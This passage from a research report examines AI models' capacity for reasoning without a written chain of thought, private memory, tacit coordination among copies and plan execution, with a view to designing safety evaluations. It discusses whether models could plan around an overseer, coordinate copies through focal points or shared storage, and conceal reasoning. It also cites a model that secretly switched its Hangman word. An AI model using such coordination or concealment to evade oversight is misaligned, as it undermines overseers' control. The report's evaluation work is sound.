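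GPT-5.5 had the longest time horizon, at about 3 minutes or 1,500 of o3-mini's reasoning tokens. The time horizon has doubled every 373 days since 2019, with a 95 percent interval of 167 to 691 days. The token horizon has doubled every 437 days, with an interval of 341 to 571 days. If the central trend continues, models will reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030, although the wide interval makes the later figure very uncertain.

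The trend changed little when the researchers used only questions with measured human times or left out any one model. It is about half as fast as the trend for software tasks on which models may reason in writing. For those tasks, an earlier study by Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 182 days. The two trends separated after GPT-4, and Ward and colleagues attribute most of the progress since then to written reasoning.

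In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, whose research this study extends, estimated a no-CoT horizon of about 3.5 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. His estimate was for easy mathematics, while the 3-minute figure for GPT-5.5 combines many kinds of task. Because a model's horizon can differ between subjects, the two figures don't show that the older model was better at unwritten reasoning.

Scores also depend on what else is in the prompt. Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45 percent of a set of fairly easy competition problems without written reasoning. The figure rose to 51 percent when the prompt included meaningless filler, such as a row of numbers, or repeated the problem several times. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) cites a larger effect for Gemini 3 Pro, where 300 tokens of counting raised accuracy from 18 to 34 percent on questions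 that require linking three facts.

Filler tokens contain no reasoning, but they give the model more positions at which to compute. As He and colleagues explain, this adds parallel computation but no sequential depth. Filler can therefore help a model use its existing layers better, but it can't replace a chain of thought when a problem needs more sequential steps than the layers provide.

These gains support Ward and colleagues' description of their figure as a lower bound. Models trained to reason at length may do unusually badly when they have to answer at once, and better prompts might bring out more of their ability. A different mix of questions could also raise the estimate. But some of the benchmarks test factual recall, so the figure doesn't measure reasoning alone.

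### Which strategies fit into three minutes

The card game from the first section shows what a person might work out in this time. After a bet, the opponent can pay one chip for a chance to win the three already in the pot, so the opponent breaks even by calling when one bet in four is a bluff. If the bettor bets every high card and a share *b* of the low cards, bluffs make up *b* ÷ (1 + *b*) of all bets. This equals one quarter when *b* = ⅓.

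Someone who already knows to look for the opponent's break-even point could probably finish this within three minutes, but someone who had to think of that approach would probably need much longer. The time horizon suggests that a model like GPT-5.5 would have a reasonable chance of doing the calculation without writing anything down, but would be less likely to come up with the method. This estimate is rough because it extrapolates from other kinds of task.

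A model that remembers the strategy doesn't need to do either. Simplified poker games are common in textbooks, and the model may recall that the answer is one in three. A plan that took experts years to develop could be just as quick to recall, so the time humans needed can greatly overstate how hard a familiar strategy is for a model.

Evaluators can test for this by changing the game, for example by raising the bet from one chip to two. The opponent then risks two chips to win four and breaks even when one bet in three is a bluff, so the bettor should bluff with half of the low cards. A model that still answers one third is probably repeating what it learned. If it answers one half, it has either worked out the new figure or remembered the general formula.

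Ward and colleagues think three minutes might be enough for a single decision, such as whether to comply with an instruction or which of several visible options to take. They think it is probably too little for complex long-term plans or for coordination with other copies of the model. The path puzzle results support this, since GPT-5.4 could trace only seven steps even with a simple method and all the necessary information in its prompt. A strategy that accounts for an overseer's possible responses would often take more steps, and the model would have to work out those responses itself.

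A stateless model also has to find its plan again in every run, and a 50 percent success rate may not be nearly enough. If ten runs each had an independent 50 percent chance of finding the plan, all ten would succeed only about one time in a thousand. But the success rate is an average over different questions, and a model might solve the same half of them every time, in which case its copies would agree much more often than independent runs would. Evaluators can test for this by giving the model each question several times and reporting the share of questions it gets right every time.

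The length of task a model can complete reliably depends on the success rate required. On the fitted curve, the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time is its 50 percent horizon divided by 4^(1/b), where b is the steepness of the curve. If b were 1, a model with a 50 percent horizon of 3 minutes would reach 80 percent only on tasks that take a person 45 seconds or less.

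## What do a private scratchpad and shared notes add?

A private scratchpad can help a model by giving it room to compute or by hiding its reasoning. If the evaluator keeps the text between turns, the scratchpad can also serve as memory. Shared notes can help separate copies of a model follow the same plan.

### Separating computation, concealment and memory

A different comparison isolates each function of a scratchpad:

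| Function | Condition without it | Condition with it |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | No written reasoning | Private reasoning, erased after each turn |
| Concealment | Visible reasoning of equal length | Private reasoning, kept between turns |
| Memory | Private reasoning, erased after each turn | Private reasoning, kept between turns |

The test of computation uses erased reasoning so that the model can't gain from remembering what it wrote. The test of concealment should compare visible reasoning with private reasoning that also stays in the conversation, because the model can reread visible reasoning later. The visible and private reasoning should also be about equally long. A model might write less when others can read it, and a lower score would then partly reflect less computation. If the task takes only one reply, it doesn't matter whether the evaluator keeps the reasoning, because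 the model has no later turn in which to use it.

How much concealment helps depends on what the model needs to write. In the card game from the first section, a bettor who names the card aloud at best breaks even, because the opponent folds when the card is high and matches every bluff. The bettor then wins one chip with a high card and loses at least one with a low card. With private thinking, the best plan still earns a third of a chip per hand. A bettor who works out only the bluffing rate aloud earns the same amount, because that plan works even against an opponent who knows it.

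A model can also use a scratchpad in ways the evaluator didn't intend. In the survival game ALEM, Tessera and colleagues removed the models' scratchpads, their messages to teammates and their reasoning, one at a time. On the hardest setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro used its scratchpad to plan ahead and gained more from it than a Gemma model did. When the Gemma model couldn't reason before acting, it seemed to reason in the scratchpad instead, although its scores still fell. An evaluator who wants to measure memory alone should therefore let the model reason outside the scratchpad.

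### Why a secret needs a private memory

Some tasks are impossible without a private memory, however much the model can compute in each turn. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* calls them Private State Interactive Tasks. The model first chooses a secret from a set of possibilities, then must answer every question according to a fixed rule that depends on the secret and the conversation so far. In Hangman, the rule is to say whether the secret word contains the guessed letter and where.

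The host in such a game has two obligations. It must keep the secret open, which means that until the rules settle the answer, at least one other word also fits everything in the public record. It must also give replies that are correct for the word it chose. The paper proves that a host who sees only the public record cannot guarantee both. A game with just two possible words, "cat" and "dog", shows why:

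1. The host chooses a word and displays three blanks. The public record is the same for both words.
2. The guesser asks whether the word contains an A. The correct answer is yes for "cat" and no for "dog".
3. The host sees only the public record, so the probability that it answers yes, *p*, can't depend on which word it chose.
4. To be sure of a correct answer, the host needs *p* = 1 if it chose "cat" and *p* = 0 if it chose "dog". No value of *p* meets both conditions.

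The host could write its word in the conversation, but then the secret would no longer be open. Answering at random doesn't help either. If the host chooses "cat" with probability *q*, its chance of a correct answer is

*qp* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)

When *q* is one half, this equals one half whatever *p* is. The same argument works for longer lists, because as long as two words still fit the record, the guesser can ask a question whose answer is different for each.

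The proof assumes that the host might have chosen either word. A host that always chooses "cat" needs no memory, because it can always answer as if the word is "cat". If it chooses "cat" 90 percent of the time, it can be right 90 percent of the time by doing the same. Language models do have favourite words. When the experimenters asked models to reveal their secret words, GPT-OSS-120B mostly said "planet", GPT-OSS-20B favoured "python" and Qwen3-235B leaned towards "apple". These preferences could explain some of the successes of models without a private memory.

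A host can also change its word without the guesser noticing. In a November 2025 trial, Gemini 3 chose "galaxy" and displayed six blanks. When the guesser asked for an A, Gemini said there was none, because by then it was reasoning about "jungle". A summary of its private reasoning showed the switch, but its public replies were all consistent with "jungle".

### The Hangman experiment

To detect such switches, the experimenters copied each conversation after four turns and continued the copies separately. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal its word. In the others, they asked whether its word was a particular candidate. The five candidates were all consistent with the conversation so far, and one of them was the revealed word. The model passed only if it confirmed the revealed word, denied the other four, and had not already named its word in public.

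The study tested four open models from 2025 and ran 50 episodes for each combination of model, task and type of memory. A simple program played the guesser. In a second task, the model played a patient with a hidden illness while the program asked yes-or-no questions about symptoms.

In the baseline condition, the models could reason privately before each reply, but the experimenters erased that reasoning afterwards. In a second condition, they kept all of it. In a third, a separate step after each reply rewrote a short set of private notes.

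| Episodes passed | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangman, reasoning erased | 2% | 12% | 4% | 12% |
| Hangman, all reasoning kept | 94% | 82% | 94% | 98% |
| Hangman, short private notes | 76% | 98% | 92% | 100% |
| Diagnosis, reasoning erased | 2% | 26% | 12% | 14% |
| Diagnosis, all reasoning kept | 66% | 54% | 16% | 82% |
| Diagnosis, short private notes | 70% | 96% | 18% | 56% |

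The models could reason before every reply in both the erased and the kept conditions, so the difference between the two conditions measures the effect of memory. In Hangman, this difference is at least 70 percentage points for every model. The memory can also be small, since the short notes usually took up fewer than 100 tokens, about a tenth of what the full reasoning needed.

The smaller differences in the table are less reliable. With all its reasoning kept, GPT-OSS-120B passed 82 percent of Hangman episodes in the main experiment, but 94 to 100 percent when the experimenters repeated the test and copied the conversation after two, four, six or eight turns. So the table is weak evidence that short notes work better than full reasoning for this model. With its reasoning erased, the model still passed only 8 to 18 percent of episodes in the repeated test.

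The study also tested four existing memory systems, which store facts from the conversation and retrieve relevant ones later. In Hangman, the secret word never appeared in the conversation, so the systems had nothing useful to retrieve, and models using them passed 0 to 14 percent of episodes. In the diagnosis task, a system called Mem0 raised GPT-OSS-120B from 26 to 50 percent. This may be chance, since there were 32 such comparisons, but the paper's claim that these systems did no better than the baseline is still clearer for Hangman than for diagnosis.

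Models with a private memory didn't always use it well. When Qwen3-32B decided for itself when to update its notes, it passed only 12 percent of Hangman episodes, compared with 92 percent when a separate step updated them after every reply. If a scratchpad doesn't raise a model's score, the evaluator should check whether the model wrote down what it needed.

Private memory was not always enough either. Qwen3-32B passed only 16 percent of diagnosis episodes when it kept all its private reasoning, and no type of memory raised this above 20 percent. It tended to name the illness in its public replies, which counts as a failure however well the model remembers. The paper suggests that training models to be open and helpful may cause this.

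Evaluators can't use Hangman to measure how much concealment helps a model, because a host that writes its word in public has already broken the rules. A model that hides its word is following the rules, so its secrecy isn't evidence of deceptive intent. Measuring the benefit of concealment requires a task like the card game, where a player can still earn something after revealing its reasoning.

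### How copies can agree without communicating

A private memory keeps a single run consistent, but other copies of the model can't read it. Copies that can't communicate follow the same plan only if they choose it independently.

People are often good at coordinating without communicating. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that they choose focal points, options that stand out for reasons other than their payoffs. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people who each choose a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if they match. Random choices would match 1 percent of the time, but many people choose 1, 50 or 100, so they match much more often.

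The chance of agreement depends on how strongly the copies favour one option and on how many copies there are. If each copy independently chooses plan *i* with probability *pᵢ*, the chance that *m* copies all choose the same plan is

P(all agree) = Σ (*pᵢ*)^*m*

For four plans, this gives:

- two copies that choose each plan with equal probability: 4 × 0.25² = 0.25
- two copies with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1: 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52
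- five copies with those same probabilities: 0.7⁵ + 3 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.17

A strong favourite is therefore much less useful to a large group than to a pair. Five copies would each have to choose the favourite about 98 percent of the time to agree 90 percent of the time.

A shared note that specifies one plan can raise the chance of agreement to 100 percent, but only if every copy reads and follows it. If each of five copies independently follows it 95 percent of the time, all five do so only 77 percent of the time.

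### How often language models match

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) used 12 open questions, such as naming a city, a colour or a positive number, to measure agreement between answers. Sixteen models from 2025 or earlier answered each question 50 times under each of three instructions, with no memory of their other answers. One instruction asked for any valid answer, one promised a reward for giving the same answer as another player, and one promised a reward for giving a different answer. The researchers also gave each of 301 people one of the three instructions.

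| Pairs that gave the same answer | Any valid answer | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |
| People | 14% | 31% | 4% |

Copies of a model agreed far more often than people did, mostly because they tend to give the same answers anyway. They agreed 58 percent of the time with no reason to do so, and rewarding matches added only 14 percentage points. The models did change their answers to match, saying "1" in 5.8 percent of cases when asked for any positive number and in 78.8 percent when they had to match another player. But copies of Claude Sonnet 4 agreed less often when they were trying to match (79 percent) than when any answer would do (89 percent).

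Even if two copies agreed 72 percent of the time, a larger group would all agree less often. On a question with that rate of pairwise agreement, the most likely answer must have a probability between 0.83 and 0.85, so five copies would all agree only 40 to 44 percent of the time.

Telling a model that the other player was an identical copy raised agreement by 1.7 points, which could be due to chance. In the game Cat & Dog, described in the first section, Hayler and colleagues found that the same information made GPT-5.2 rely on a signal whose meaning the players had never agreed on. The results may differ because copies that name a city only have to make the same choice, while copies that use a signal must also interpret it the same way.

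Models can also miss options that people find obvious. Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with about 50 people each in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each model answered every question 90 times, with the options in three random orders. One question offered champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing as a prize. Two people trying to match would do so about 87 percent of the time, usually by choosing money. The models often chose chocolate and would match each other about 54 percent of the time. They would match slightly more often, 56 percent of the time, when the instructions didn't mention matching.

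Aharon and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, but matching did not clearly improve and in some cases declined. The larger model often reasoned at length and then fell back on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing the first option in the list, even though the list was in random order.

Longer reasoning can also produce more reasons to prefer different options. On a question about the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people mostly chose 2000 when guessing what a partner would choose. Models often chose 1979 because it is the only prime. When prompted to think like someone from Nottingham, with high reasoning effort, GPT-OSS-120B often chose 1978, the year the city's football club won the league. A private scratchpad gives each copy more room for such reasoning, but the copy still can't see which reasons the others will find persuasive.

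### Different choices and larger teams

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen models in games in which each player knew that the others were running the same model. The players each chose once, at the same time, with no messages or earlier rounds. The researchers compared the results with a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by switching alone. On their scale, 0 is the result of the worst equilibrium in which all players use the same strategy, 1 is the best joint result and −1 is the worst joint result.

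In two-player games, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.00 in five of the seven game types. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four types and between 0.47 and 0.60 in the other three. Increasing the options from two to ten made little difference. These scores measure how well the models planned their choices rather than how well they carried them out, because each model stated a probability for every option and the researchers calculated the average result.

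Eleven small open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, did worse, especially when the players had to choose different options. Several scored below −0.5 in those games. Copies that reason alike tend to make the same choice, which helps them match but makes it harder to divide up roles. If two copies have identical information and nothing to tell them apart, their chance of choosing differently is 1 − Σ *pᵢ*², where *pᵢ* is the probability that each copy picks option *i*. When there are two roles, they can divide them correctly at most half the time.

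Only the small models played in teams, because testing the two stronger ones would have cost too much. The team games had four to six players in two teams. In the game that rewarded both teams for making similar choices, the best two models scored 0.13 when each player had two options, and most of the others scored below 0. With a third option, one of those two, Gemma 4 e4B, fell to −0.12. This suggests that success in pairs may not carry over to teams, but it is unclear whether stronger models have the same difficulty.

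### What communication changes

Very short messages can be enough to get models to cooperate. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) describes a small pilot study of Stag Hunt, a game in which hunting a stag together pays the most but each player can take a smaller, safer reward alone. Four different models never cooperated when they played without communicating, but cooperated 96.7 percent of the time when each could send one word. In groups of two pairs from the same model families, cooperation rose from 52.2 to 100 percent. The messages were not binding, so the players also had to trust one another to act as they had indicated.

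In ALEM, Tessera and colleagues removed three things, and losing messages between teammates reduced coordination the most for both models. Losing messages had a smaller and inconsistent effect on ordinary progress, lowering Gemini's score by 2.2 percentage points and raising the Gemma model's by 1 point. The messages seem to have helped the models work together rather than play better in general. Gemini used about 36 percent of its messages to coordinate timing and the Gemma model about 22 percent, which may help explain why Gemini coordinated better.

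Copies that run at different times can use shared notes to coordinate their plans and roles. If each copy records the role it has taken, the next copy can choose another.

Copies may also communicate through shared storage, even if nobody told them it could be used that way. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) studied agents that didn't know any others were present and that succeeded jointly only through a shared memory store. An evaluator testing copies without shared notes should therefore make sure they share no files or stored memory.

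A higher score with shared notes doesn't show that coordination was the only problem, because notes can also spare later copies from having to find a plan. Suppose each of five copies has an independent 50 percent chance of finding the one good plan. Without notes, all five find it about 3 percent of the time. If the first copy writes down its plan and the others follow it, all five have the good plan 50 percent of the time. The note makes the copies agree, but each copy's chance of having the good plan is still 50 percent.

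If all five copies write down a proposal before any of them acts, at least one proposal is good about 97 percent of the time, and the copies can all follow it if they can recognise it. The increase from 3 to 50 percent comes from agreement, and the further increase to 97 percent comes from having more chances to find a good plan.

An evaluator can isolate the effect of agreement by listing several equally good plans in every copy's prompt and comparing scores with and without a shared note that names one of them. Every copy knows a good plan in both conditions, so any gain from the note must come from the copies following the same plan.

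## Does telling a model the strategy let it succeed?

Telling a model the strategy helps if the model couldn't have found it alone but can carry it out. On tasks with long solutions, models often fail even when they know what to do, because a small chance of error at each step adds up.

### A hint to play at random

Yang (2025), in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, tested models on a two-player horse-racing game. Each player has seven horses, with speeds from 1 to 7. In every round, both players choose an unused horse at the same time. The faster horse earns a point, and horses of equal speed split it. The player with more points after seven rounds wins the tournament.

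Nobody can outguess a player who always chooses at random among the remaining horses. Against such a player, each horse is equally likely to meet any of the seven opposing horses. A horse of speed *i* beats *i* − 1 of them and ties with one, so it earns (*i* − ½) ÷ 7 points on average. Together, the seven horses earn

(½ + 1½ + 2½ + 3½ + 4½ + 5½ + 6½) ÷ 7 = 3½

This is half the points, whatever order the horses run in. Neither player can gain by switching plans, so random play by both is a Nash equilibrium.

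Yang wanted to test whether models would decide to play at random, without also testing whether they can produce random choices. Before each round, a program drew a random horse for each player and showed it to that player privately. A model could then play at random by picking the suggested horse.

The models played under three prompts:

- a framed prompt, which recounted an old Chinese story about winning horse races and encouraged clever play
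- a neutral prompt, which gave only the rules
- a hinted prompt, which stated that choosing uniformly at random is the equilibrium

Yang treated Doubao 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 mini as weaker models, and GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash as stronger ones. Every model played ten tournaments against each model, including itself.

Wins can't show whether a model randomised, because every plan does equally well against a random opponent. Yang compared two explanations of a model's choices: that it generally accepted the suggestions, or that it ignored them. With seven horses left, accepting a suggestion counts 4.6 to 1 in favour of the first explanation, and rejecting it counts 2.5 to 1 against. If a model accepted every suggestion in a tournament, the odds would be about 617 to 1 in favour of the first explanation.

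With the hint, the stronger models accepted the suggestions more often, especially when they played one another. The weaker models played predictably under all three prompts. Doubao, for example, kept using its fastest horses early. The hint gave these models the strategy and the program gave them the random choices, so their problem was apparently that they didn't understand the advice or didn't act on it.

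The framed prompt sometimes led even the stronger models to play predictably. With this prompt and no hint, o4-mini at first guessed correctly that random play was the equilibrium, but later suspected that the best strategy was more complicated.

Stronger models also sensibly stopped randomising against weaker ones. Random play earns half the points on average, even against a predictable opponent, but a player who can predict the opponent's next horse can earn more. An evaluator who counted every departure from the hint as poor execution would have penalised these models for playing well. The study ran only ten tournaments per pair and used models from early 2025, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

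### Better plans and better coders

In programming, researchers can give a model another model's plan and see how much it helps. In *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) had one model write a numbered plan for each problem and another write the program. The plans could describe data structures, special cases and the order of operations, but could not include code. Each planner wrote three plans per problem, and every coder received the same three.

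The results for two of the models on LiveCodeBench, a set of 175 contest-style problems, show the effect of changing the planner and the coder separately:

| Problems solved | DeepSeek-V4-Pro writes the code | GPT-5.6 Sol writes the code |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro writes the plan | 50.7% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol writes the plan | 72.2% | 66.9% |

Replacing DeepSeek-V4-Pro with GPT-5.6 Sol adds 21.5 percentage points when only the planner is replaced and 9.3 when only the coder is. The Shapley calculation described earlier, which averages over both orders of replacement, attributes 14.2 points to the planner and 2.0 to the coder. The coder's share is small partly because DeepSeek-V4-Pro implemented GPT-5.6 Sol's plans better than GPT-5.6 Sol itself did. On Code2Bench, a set of 217 shorter programming tasks, the same calculation attributes 4.3 points to the planner and 0.6 to the coder.

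The gain seems to come from what the plans contain, since models did not benefit just from writing one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 53.7 percent of the LiveCodeBench problems without a plan and 50.7 percent with its own. A plan that suits the model poorly can also lower its score, as some hints did in earlier examples. Qwen3.8-27B's score fell from 58.3 to 50.9 percent when it followed plans from an older Qwen model.

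A good plan helped less when the model could not implement it in code. GPT-5.6 Sol's plans raised Gemma-3-27B's solve rate from 30.3 to 52.0 percent, but the smaller Gemma-3-4B's only from 18.9 to 26.1 percent. With the same plans, the larger model solved 25.9 percentage points more. Planning mattered more than coding in the comparison of DeepSeek-V4-Pro with GPT-5.6 Sol because both models could already write competent code.

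Wang and colleagues switched off the models' optional reasoning modes. A coder that can reason at length may work out much of the plan itself, so a better planner could help it less. The plans also specified details such as data structures, which an evaluator might count as execution. The 14.2 points are therefore best read as the value of a detailed plan, not just the choice of strategy.

Extra planning does not help on every task. In *Embo-Harness* (2026), frontier models controlled robots that handle objects. In one condition, an additional model call divided the task into subtasks before the robot started. This took longer and worked no better than letting the model plan as it acted. A model rather than an expert wrote the plan, so a better plan might still have helped.

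### Puzzles with the algorithm supplied

Some puzzles have a simple method but a long solution. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. The player may move only one disk at a time and may never put a disk on a smaller one. The method has three steps:

1. Move all the disks except the largest to the spare peg.
2. Move the largest disk to the target peg.
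3. Move the other disks on top of it.

Steps 1 and 3 are the same puzzle with one fewer disk, so the player repeats the method until only one disk is left to move. A stack of *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on this puzzle and others at increasing sizes. Accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi began to collapse at seven or eight disks. It still collapsed at roughly the same size when the prompt included the complete algorithm and the models only had to carry it out.

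The researchers had expected the algorithm to help, because following a solution should take less computation than finding one. They concluded that the models have trouble executing logical steps, and described this as a limit on reasoning. The study drew several objections.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) argues that the models may fail because the answers are too long. But an eight-disk solution needs only about 2,550 tokens, at about ten tokens per move, and the models could write 64,000. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse comes well before this limit and suggests that models choose to stop early. In one replication, a model wrote that it was stopping "to avoid making this too long".

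If a model simply stopped early, its list of moves would be correct up to that point. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the lists contain mistakes, and that with eight disks the first wrong move typically comes around move 40 of 255. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) also tested the length explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and giving it the current position each time. It still failed at about eight disks. Output length therefore can't be the whole explanation, though it may contribute in larger puzzles.

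Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Their accuracy was very high, although he ran few trials. A correct program shows that the model knows the method, but a computer generates the 32,767 moves. This result counts against the broad claim that the models can't reason, but supports the narrower claim that they fail in carrying out the method.

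Supplying the algorithm may not have helped because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard textbook exercise, so the models probably knew the method already. The experiment is good evidence that the models weren't limited by not knowing the strategy for this puzzle, but weak evidence about how a hint would affect a model that doesn't know the strategy.

Shojaee and colleagues tried to answer this objection with a less familiar puzzle, Checker Jumping. Red and blue checkers stand at opposite ends of a row with one gap between them, and the player must swap the two colours by sliding or jumping forward. Supplying the algorithm again brought no meaningful improvement. However, this algorithm tries each legal move and backtracks when it gets stuck, so the model still has to find the solution. The test therefore can't separate strategy from execution the way the Tower of Hanoi test can.

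*LEAD* (2026) reports better results on the same kind of checkers puzzle with the solution strategy in the prompt. Using the paper's method for breaking up the task, o4-mini solved puzzles with up to 13 checkers of each colour. Dividing the task more strictly into separate steps failed beyond 11. The models in the earlier study were already failing with four, but the two studies used different models and methods, so the strategy may not explain all of the improvement.

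Another objection is that the original study included unsolvable cases of a puzzle in which pairs of actors and agents must cross a river. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three people. Shojaee and colleagues later limited this part of their analysis to fewer than six pairs, and they point out that models usually failed with only three pairs, where the solution takes 11 moves.

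Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable versions of the river-crossing puzzle. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved it with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves. It had much more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where far fewer sequences of moves work. So the number of moves is a poor guide to difficulty across different puzzles, and a model may fail even a short puzzle because it has trouble finding a solution.

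### A task with nothing left to plan

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed a task that requires almost no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary of common five-letter words, each assigned a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model receives one or more words and must add their values to a running total.

For example, if "apple" is 40, "chair" is −15 and "river" is 22, a model that receives these words one at a time should answer 40, 25 and 47. The words serve as the plan because they specify which steps to take and in what order, and the dictionary supplies the knowledge. The model only has to look up each number and add it to the running total, so nearly any mistake is a failure of execution.

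If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it completes *t* steps without an error with probability *pᵗ*. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate *s* and solving for *t* gives the horizon length:

H_s = ln(*s*) ÷ ln(*p*)

For a 50 percent success rate and 99 percent accuracy per step, this is

ln(0.5) ÷ ln(0.99) = −0.6931 ÷ −0.01005 ≈ 69 steps

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time |
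|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Cutting the error rate tenfold makes the horizon about ten times longer. A short test would hardly distinguish a model with 99 percent accuracy from one with 99.9 percent, but the difference is large on a task with several hundred steps.

In the first experiment, the models received one word per turn and had to answer without written reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs. If its accuracy had been constant, that accuracy would have been at most about 95.5 percent per turn, well below its performance at the start.

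Larger models generally lasted longer, even though they had no planning to do and the dictionary was in the prompt. A larger model's higher score therefore doesn't prove that it found a better strategy.

### Where the horizon formula fails

The formula assumes that accuracy stays the same at every step, but in the experiments it fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues considered two causes. The growing conversation might make the task harder, or a model might make more mistakes after seeing its own earlier ones.

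To separate these causes, they replaced the models' past answers with answers containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Smaller models were less accurate than at the start even when the history was completely correct, so the length of the conversation itself reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were nearly perfect after a correct history, but they too became less accurate when the history contained errors.

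Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. It likely happens because language models learn to continue text in the way it has gone so far, so a record full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely. Asking models to check their answers did not fully solve the problem. Removing old turns from the conversation reduced it.

The formula's horizon ends at the first error, and self-conditioning begins only after an error, so it can't shorten that horizon. Self-conditioning matters more in tasks where a model can recover from a few mistakes, because getting one step wrong may make the model less likely to complete the rest, even if that mistake did little damage.

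Errors may also cluster on particular steps. In *LEAD*, they were concentrated on a few hard ones, and taking a majority vote over several attempts didn't help when a model was consistently wrong on a step. Average accuracy doesn't show this clustering. A model with a 1 percent chance of error at every step completes a 100-step task 37 percent of the time, while one that is always right on 99 steps and always wrong on the other has the same 99 percent accuracy but never completes the task.

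The formula also assumes that no error can be repaired. In many practical tasks, a model can notice a failure and try again, so the number of steps is not fixed in advance. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80, so a long run may reflect many errors rather than a demanding task. An evaluator using the formula should count the steps the task requires, not the steps the model took.

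### Written reasoning also improves execution

Sinha and colleagues then measured how many words a model could process in a single turn, taking the largest number for which its total was correct at least 80 percent of the time.

| Model | Steps in one turn |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, without written reasoning | fewer than 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with reasoning | more than 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |
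| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |

DeepSeek-R1 is DeepSeek-V3 with further training in reasoning, so comparing them combines the effects of training and of written reasoning. But prompting models to write out their steps also helped, while a majority vote over several answers helped only slightly. Reasoning models from the Qwen3 family also showed no self-conditioning, as their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer in the conversation was wrong.

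If the formula held exactly, GPT-5's result would correspond to about one error in 9,800 steps and Claude Sonnet 4's to one in 1,900. Both error rates are tiny, but GPT-5 can complete a task five times as long.

These figures date from September 2025, and today's models may do much better on the running sum. Newer models still lose accuracy on other long tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models can write code for 3D scenes in which one event causes the next. GPT-6 Astra's score on one set of tasks was about four fifths lower for 13-step sequences than for short ones. The score fell less when Astra worked through OpenAI's Codex coding tool. These tasks also require the model to design the scene, so execution may not be the only cause of the decline.

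*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) tested 15 frontier models on 77 long command-line tasks. It attributes their difficulties partly to reasoning about individual steps, but also to sustaining useful work, preserving progress and finishing partial solutions. Execution may therefore still limit current models, although the task lengths at which they fail may have changed a great deal.

In the running-sum tests, the models had the complete plan with or without written reasoning, so the reasoning must have helped them carry it out. If a private scratchpad raises a model's score in a safety test, the model may have found a better strategy, but it may also have followed the same one with fewer mistakes.

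An evaluator can distinguish these explanations by also testing the scratchpad with the best strategy in the prompt. In the invented example from the second section, the scratchpad raised the score by 0.15 without a supplied strategy and by 0.25 with one. The model already had the strategy in the second case, so the 0.25 gain can't come from finding it. The 0.15 gain could come from finding a strategy, carrying it out better, or both, and reading the model's notes could help show which.

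More room to reason doesn't guarantee more reasoning or better results. Shojaee and colleagues found that models wrote more as puzzles became harder, but less as they neared the difficulty at which their accuracy collapsed, even though they had plenty of tokens left. In *Embo-Harness*, medium reasoning effort worked better than high effort for controlling robots.

### Do models follow the plans they declare?

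In the running-sum task, the model receives the next step of the plan in every turn. A model that works from a longer plan must also keep to it while reacting to new information. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three models on four sets of tasks. Each model wrote a plan, which stayed in the prompt while the model chose its actions one at a time. A checking program counted a run as following the plan if every step it could check appeared in the declared order, even with extra actions in between.

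| Runs that followed the plan | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks in a text game (ALFWorld) | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
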